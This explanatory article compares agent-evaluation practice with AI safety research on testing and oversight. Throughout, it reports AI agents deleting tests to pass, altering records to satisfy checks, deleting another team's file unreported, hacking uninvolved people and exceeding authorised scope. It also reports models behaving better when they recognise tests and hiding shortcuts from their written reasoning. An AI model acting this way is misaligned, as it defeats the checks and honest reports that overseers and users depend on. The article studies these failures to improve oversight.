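| Loop | What the agent works on | Feedback | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The steps of one task | Results from tools | Minutes |
| Task | One piece of work, retried until it meets a specification | Tests | Hours |
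| Product | A whole codebase and its list of pending work | Bug reports, logs, users' comments | Continuous |
| System | The agent's own prompts, software, models and evals | Evals and judges | Days to weeks |

The shop's assistant runs an execution loop when it searches for a jacket, while prompt learning is a system loop. In March 2026, Karpathy built a small system loop, a program of about 630 lines that ran 50 experiments overnight on one graphics processor, changing its code and checking the result each time.

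A task loop can meet its stated goal and still defeat its purpose. In Arize's *The agent reliability gap*, a report based on interviews with practitioners, Michael Grinich, founder of the software company WorkOS, describes an agent that had to make sure all the tests passed. It deleted them, "because then none of them would fail", and the team could no longer use them to check whether the software worked.

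A team can prevent this trick by keeping the tests where the agent can't change them. In the SWE-bench experiments, Arize ran the benchmark's own tests after the agent had finished, so deleting tests would not have improved the agent's score. A system loop is harder to protect because it is allowed to revise the evals, and an agent could raise its score by loosening the criteria.

Protected evals can fail too. Suppose the shop counts a reply as correct if every delivery date in it matches the delivery system's record. An assistant that stops giving dates will pass every time, and customers will no longer know when their jackets will arrive. The shop needs a second eval to check that the assistant answered the question, and somebody has to notice that this eval is missing.

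Dhinakaran and Voss give that kind of work to people. They place an outer loop around the other four, the "oversight loop", in which people set goals, allocate budgets and stop work that isn't worth continuing. They treat autonomy as a separate setting for each loop. For example, the shop could let its assistant answer customers without supervision but require a person to approve every change to its code.

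Developers disagree about how far to turn these settings up. Warp, which makes coding tools, put one of its own codebases under an agent system. Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, describes starting with low-risk code and raising the share of changes that go in automatically from 20 percent towards 60. Geoffrey Litt of Notion argues that people who delegate their understanding to an agent will eventually be replaced by it. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer thinks enthusiasm for loops has grown faster than the engineering behind them, though he isn't opposed to using them.

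Dhinakaran and Voss don't take a side. They think it's more useful to ask what information a team needs to choose each setting, and they recommend examining traces continuously, which is what Arize sells. But they also report that the pace of an Anthropic team that hands much of its coding to an agent is limited by the reviews people kept for themselves, and by how well people can follow the agent's work. Similarly, Lopatecki said in his talk that the bottleneck has moved from writing a fix to being confident that it's the right one.

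Signal could ease this problem or make it worse. Suppose agents open 40 pull requests a day and an engineer needs half an hour to review each one properly. Reviewing them all takes 20 hours, the full-time work of two and a half engineers. If better evidence halves the time per review, the team saves 10 hours, but it loses them again if the agents open twice as many requests. The team could then review less carefully or decide which changes don't need a person. The shop might let a reworded product description go out once it passes the tests, but require an engineer's approval for anything that affects payments or the evals themselves.

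## How does her approach compare with AI safety researchers' views on testing and oversight?

Dhinakaran doesn't draw this comparison. Her talks and articles are about products that fail their users, and she takes no position in them on catastrophic risk or on models that pursue their own goals. AI safety researchers study both. Much of their work is on *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Like her, they rely on tests, records and model judges, but they also want to know how a system would behave in situations it has never encountered, where a single failure might do lasting damage.

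### Mistakes and misalignment

An application can fail even if its model is pursuing the right goal. For example, the shop's assistant may look up delivery dates with the wrong postcode. A misaligned model pursues a goal that its developers and users didn't intend, and it may do so competently. Suppose the assistant finds that no waterproof jacket can arrive by Friday, so it changes the date in the delivery system's record and promises Friday anyway. The reply matches the altered record, so it passes the check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) likewise treats misalignment and accidents as separate risks.

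The repairs differ too. Correcting how the agent extracts postcodes should stop that error. Blocking changes to the delivery record is also sensible, but if the model's goal is to pass the check, it may find another way to pass.

It can be hard to tell from a trace which kind of failure has occurred. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. It may not have known that anyone needed the file, or it may have known and put freeing space first. An engineer could check whether the agent had looked up who was using the file, then run the task again with an explicit warning. If the agent still deleted the file, ignorance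 would be a poor explanation. The same question applies to the WorkOS agent that deleted its own tests.

Companies have an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) lists, among criticisms of Anthropic, the company's letter to Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked uninvolved people. The company blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration may explain how a model could reach other people's systems, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked them.

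### Where the two approaches agree

Safety researchers share Dhinakaran's view that tests before release miss much of what happens in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a multinational review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that reliable testing before release had become harder. In September 2026 OpenAI added to the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both testing before launch and monitoring afterward.

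The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes such monitoring a legal duty. Companies that supply high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, which Dhinakaran discussed in her 2021 writing on bias and accountability. The EU has since moved to postpone the main rules for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

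OpenAI has also turned a failure in use into a test, much as Dhinakaran recommends. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but Arize's experiment with the coding agent Cline showed that gains on familiar cases can shrink on new ones.

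### When a model recognises the test

A prepared test is less informative if the model can tell it's being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *I think you're testing me* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, worried in March that test recognition was weakening Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In November, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

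peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how much this knowledge can matter. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Sometimes the prompt began with an extra line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Without that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, and with it in 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

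Still, a team that had tried only the labelled version would have expected a shortcut in about one run in 14, while the agent took a shortcut in one in three runs of the unlabelled version. This strengthens Dhinakaran's case for online evals, because production traces record what the agent did with real requests. It also suggests comparing results from both kinds of eval. If the shop's assistant fails 2 percent of prepared requests and 8 percent of similar real ones, the team should find out why. The prepared requests may be too easy, or the assistant may be treating them differently.

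Monitoring real use doesn't remove the problem, though. A model that behaves well when the context suggests that someone will check its work may also behave well on every routine request. The situations that most worry safety researchers, such as a chance to disable the monitoring itself, may be too rare to appear in a month of traces.

### Harm that can't be undone

Dhinakaran's method of repair starts with a failure, so it suits failures that are frequent and do little harm, such as a jacket arriving late. It is much less suited to an agent that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody should have to wait for that failure to happen in order to learn from it.

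A long record without failures helps less than one might expect. If every run has the same probability *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 100,000 runs without a failure, a team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. That may be low enough for the shop. If the assistant issued a million refunds of $90 each, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean about 30 wrong refunds, costing $2,700. But that limit would be too high if each failure could kill thousands of people. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about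 three billion runs without a failure. At the rate Arize runs evals for all its customers combined, that would take two and a half years.

Even those runs would have to be independent and resemble future use. Gray Swan's test for shortcuts has 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. The repetitions help measure how consistent a model is, but they don't add new scenarios. If a model passed every run, and the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations it would meet, it could still fail in up to about 11 percent of those situations. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the shop lets its assistant set prices, the 100,000 clean runs can't rule out a new kind of failure, because they came from an assistant that couldn't set prices.

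Safety researchers therefore put more weight on checks before release, and on deciding in advance what a bad result would mean. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out protocols for detecting when a model reaches dangerous capability levels and for preparing safeguards beforehand. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

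Dhinakaran also wants a new version to pass tests before its release, so the disagreement is partly about who should make the decision. If the shop releases a bad assistant, most of the harm falls on the shop and its customers. A catastrophe would harm people who never used the product, which is one argument for giving the decision to a public authority. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which isn't law, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer.

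### Repairs that hide the fault

Fixing the failures a team can see may also make the rest harder to find. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run where this happened. Developers often penalise a model in training for shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. In this run, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, but the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

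Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further figure from Google's full report: features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, then for every 100 at the start of training, the numbers would have changed like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
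| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already documented models leaving things out of their reasoning, so it was not a complete record even before the penalty.

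Prompt learning is less exposed to this problem because it produces written rules that an engineer can inspect, whereas Google's run adjusted the model's internal numbers, which nobody can simply read. A trace also includes the tool calls that the software recorded, so an agent can't hide a call by leaving it out of its reasoning.

But a team that keeps whichever instructions produce the fewest flagged failures could still hide some failures. Suppose the rewriting model adds a rule that replies should be short and not mention technical problems. The shop's assistant then stops telling customers when a stock check has failed. A judge that reads only the replies will flag fewer failures, even though just as many stock checks are failing. The team can reduce this risk by evaluating the tool results too, and by keeping one check out of the rewriting process and comparing its results with the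 judge's. The risk grows if a company later trains a model on the judge's labels, because it then loses the readable rules.

### Judging a more capable system

A golden dataset is a good way to check a judge that evaluates delivery dates, because anyone can look up the correct date. It works less well when an agent does something people struggle to assess, such as writing thousands of lines of specialised code.

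peralice almost mislabelled some of Fable 5.2's work for this reason. An automated grader had marked several runs as cheating, but the model's account of them sounded so honest that peralice, after skimming the runs, suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had claimed, and the difference was material. If peralice's first impressions had gone into a golden dataset, a team following Dhinakaran's method would have "corrected" a judge that was right.

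Research on weaker systems overseeing stronger ones gives some idea of how quickly this could get worse. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or out-argue another system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 higher is expected to take about 91 percent of the points. They estimated that oversight of a system with that lead would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only about 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw planted in code. These estimates come from games, and an engineer has advantages the overseers lacked, such as being able to run the code.

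Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10 percent of failures would together miss only 1 percent if their errors were independent, but still 10 percent if they missed the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. Arize's advice to use a different model as the judge is still sound, but models from different companies can still make the same errors.

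### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer tries to build a safety case from imperfect evidence. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also relied on monitoring and other safeguards, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It acknowledged as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

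Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

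The review was fairly lightweight, as the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked their work. METR, which had much more access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

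If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, its successor may not be. METR is finding those limits harder to establish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR couldn't use these tasks to set an upper bound on the model's abilities, though it judged from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

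### The case for evidence from use

An engineer who shares Dhinakaran's outlook could reply that most failures today are ordinary, and that a team can measure and fix them without first determining the model's goals. A company that can't find out why its assistant promised the wrong delivery date is also unlikely to notice subtle sabotage.

Ordinary failures may be evidence about safety. Cawley (2026) reported on that possibility in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which covered Gray Swan's test results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took improper shortcuts 62.8 percent of the time in those tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 percent. A company choosing between them for unsupervised work should take this gap seriously. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was showing more awareness of tests, so some of its good score could come from recognising Gray Swan's. Traces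 from real use would help check this. If shortcuts were about as rare in production, test recognition couldn't explain much of the result.

Engineers also know how to investigate doubts like METR's about Anthropic's monitoring. A company could plant known failures in its records and count how many its monitors catch, as Apollo Research did with coding agents. It would have to plant subtle failures as well as obvious ones, and people outside the monitoring team should design some of them. The count would still cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to plant. The people in Dhinakaran and Voss's oversight loop would therefore still have to decide how much to let an agent do without a complete list of the ways it might fail.
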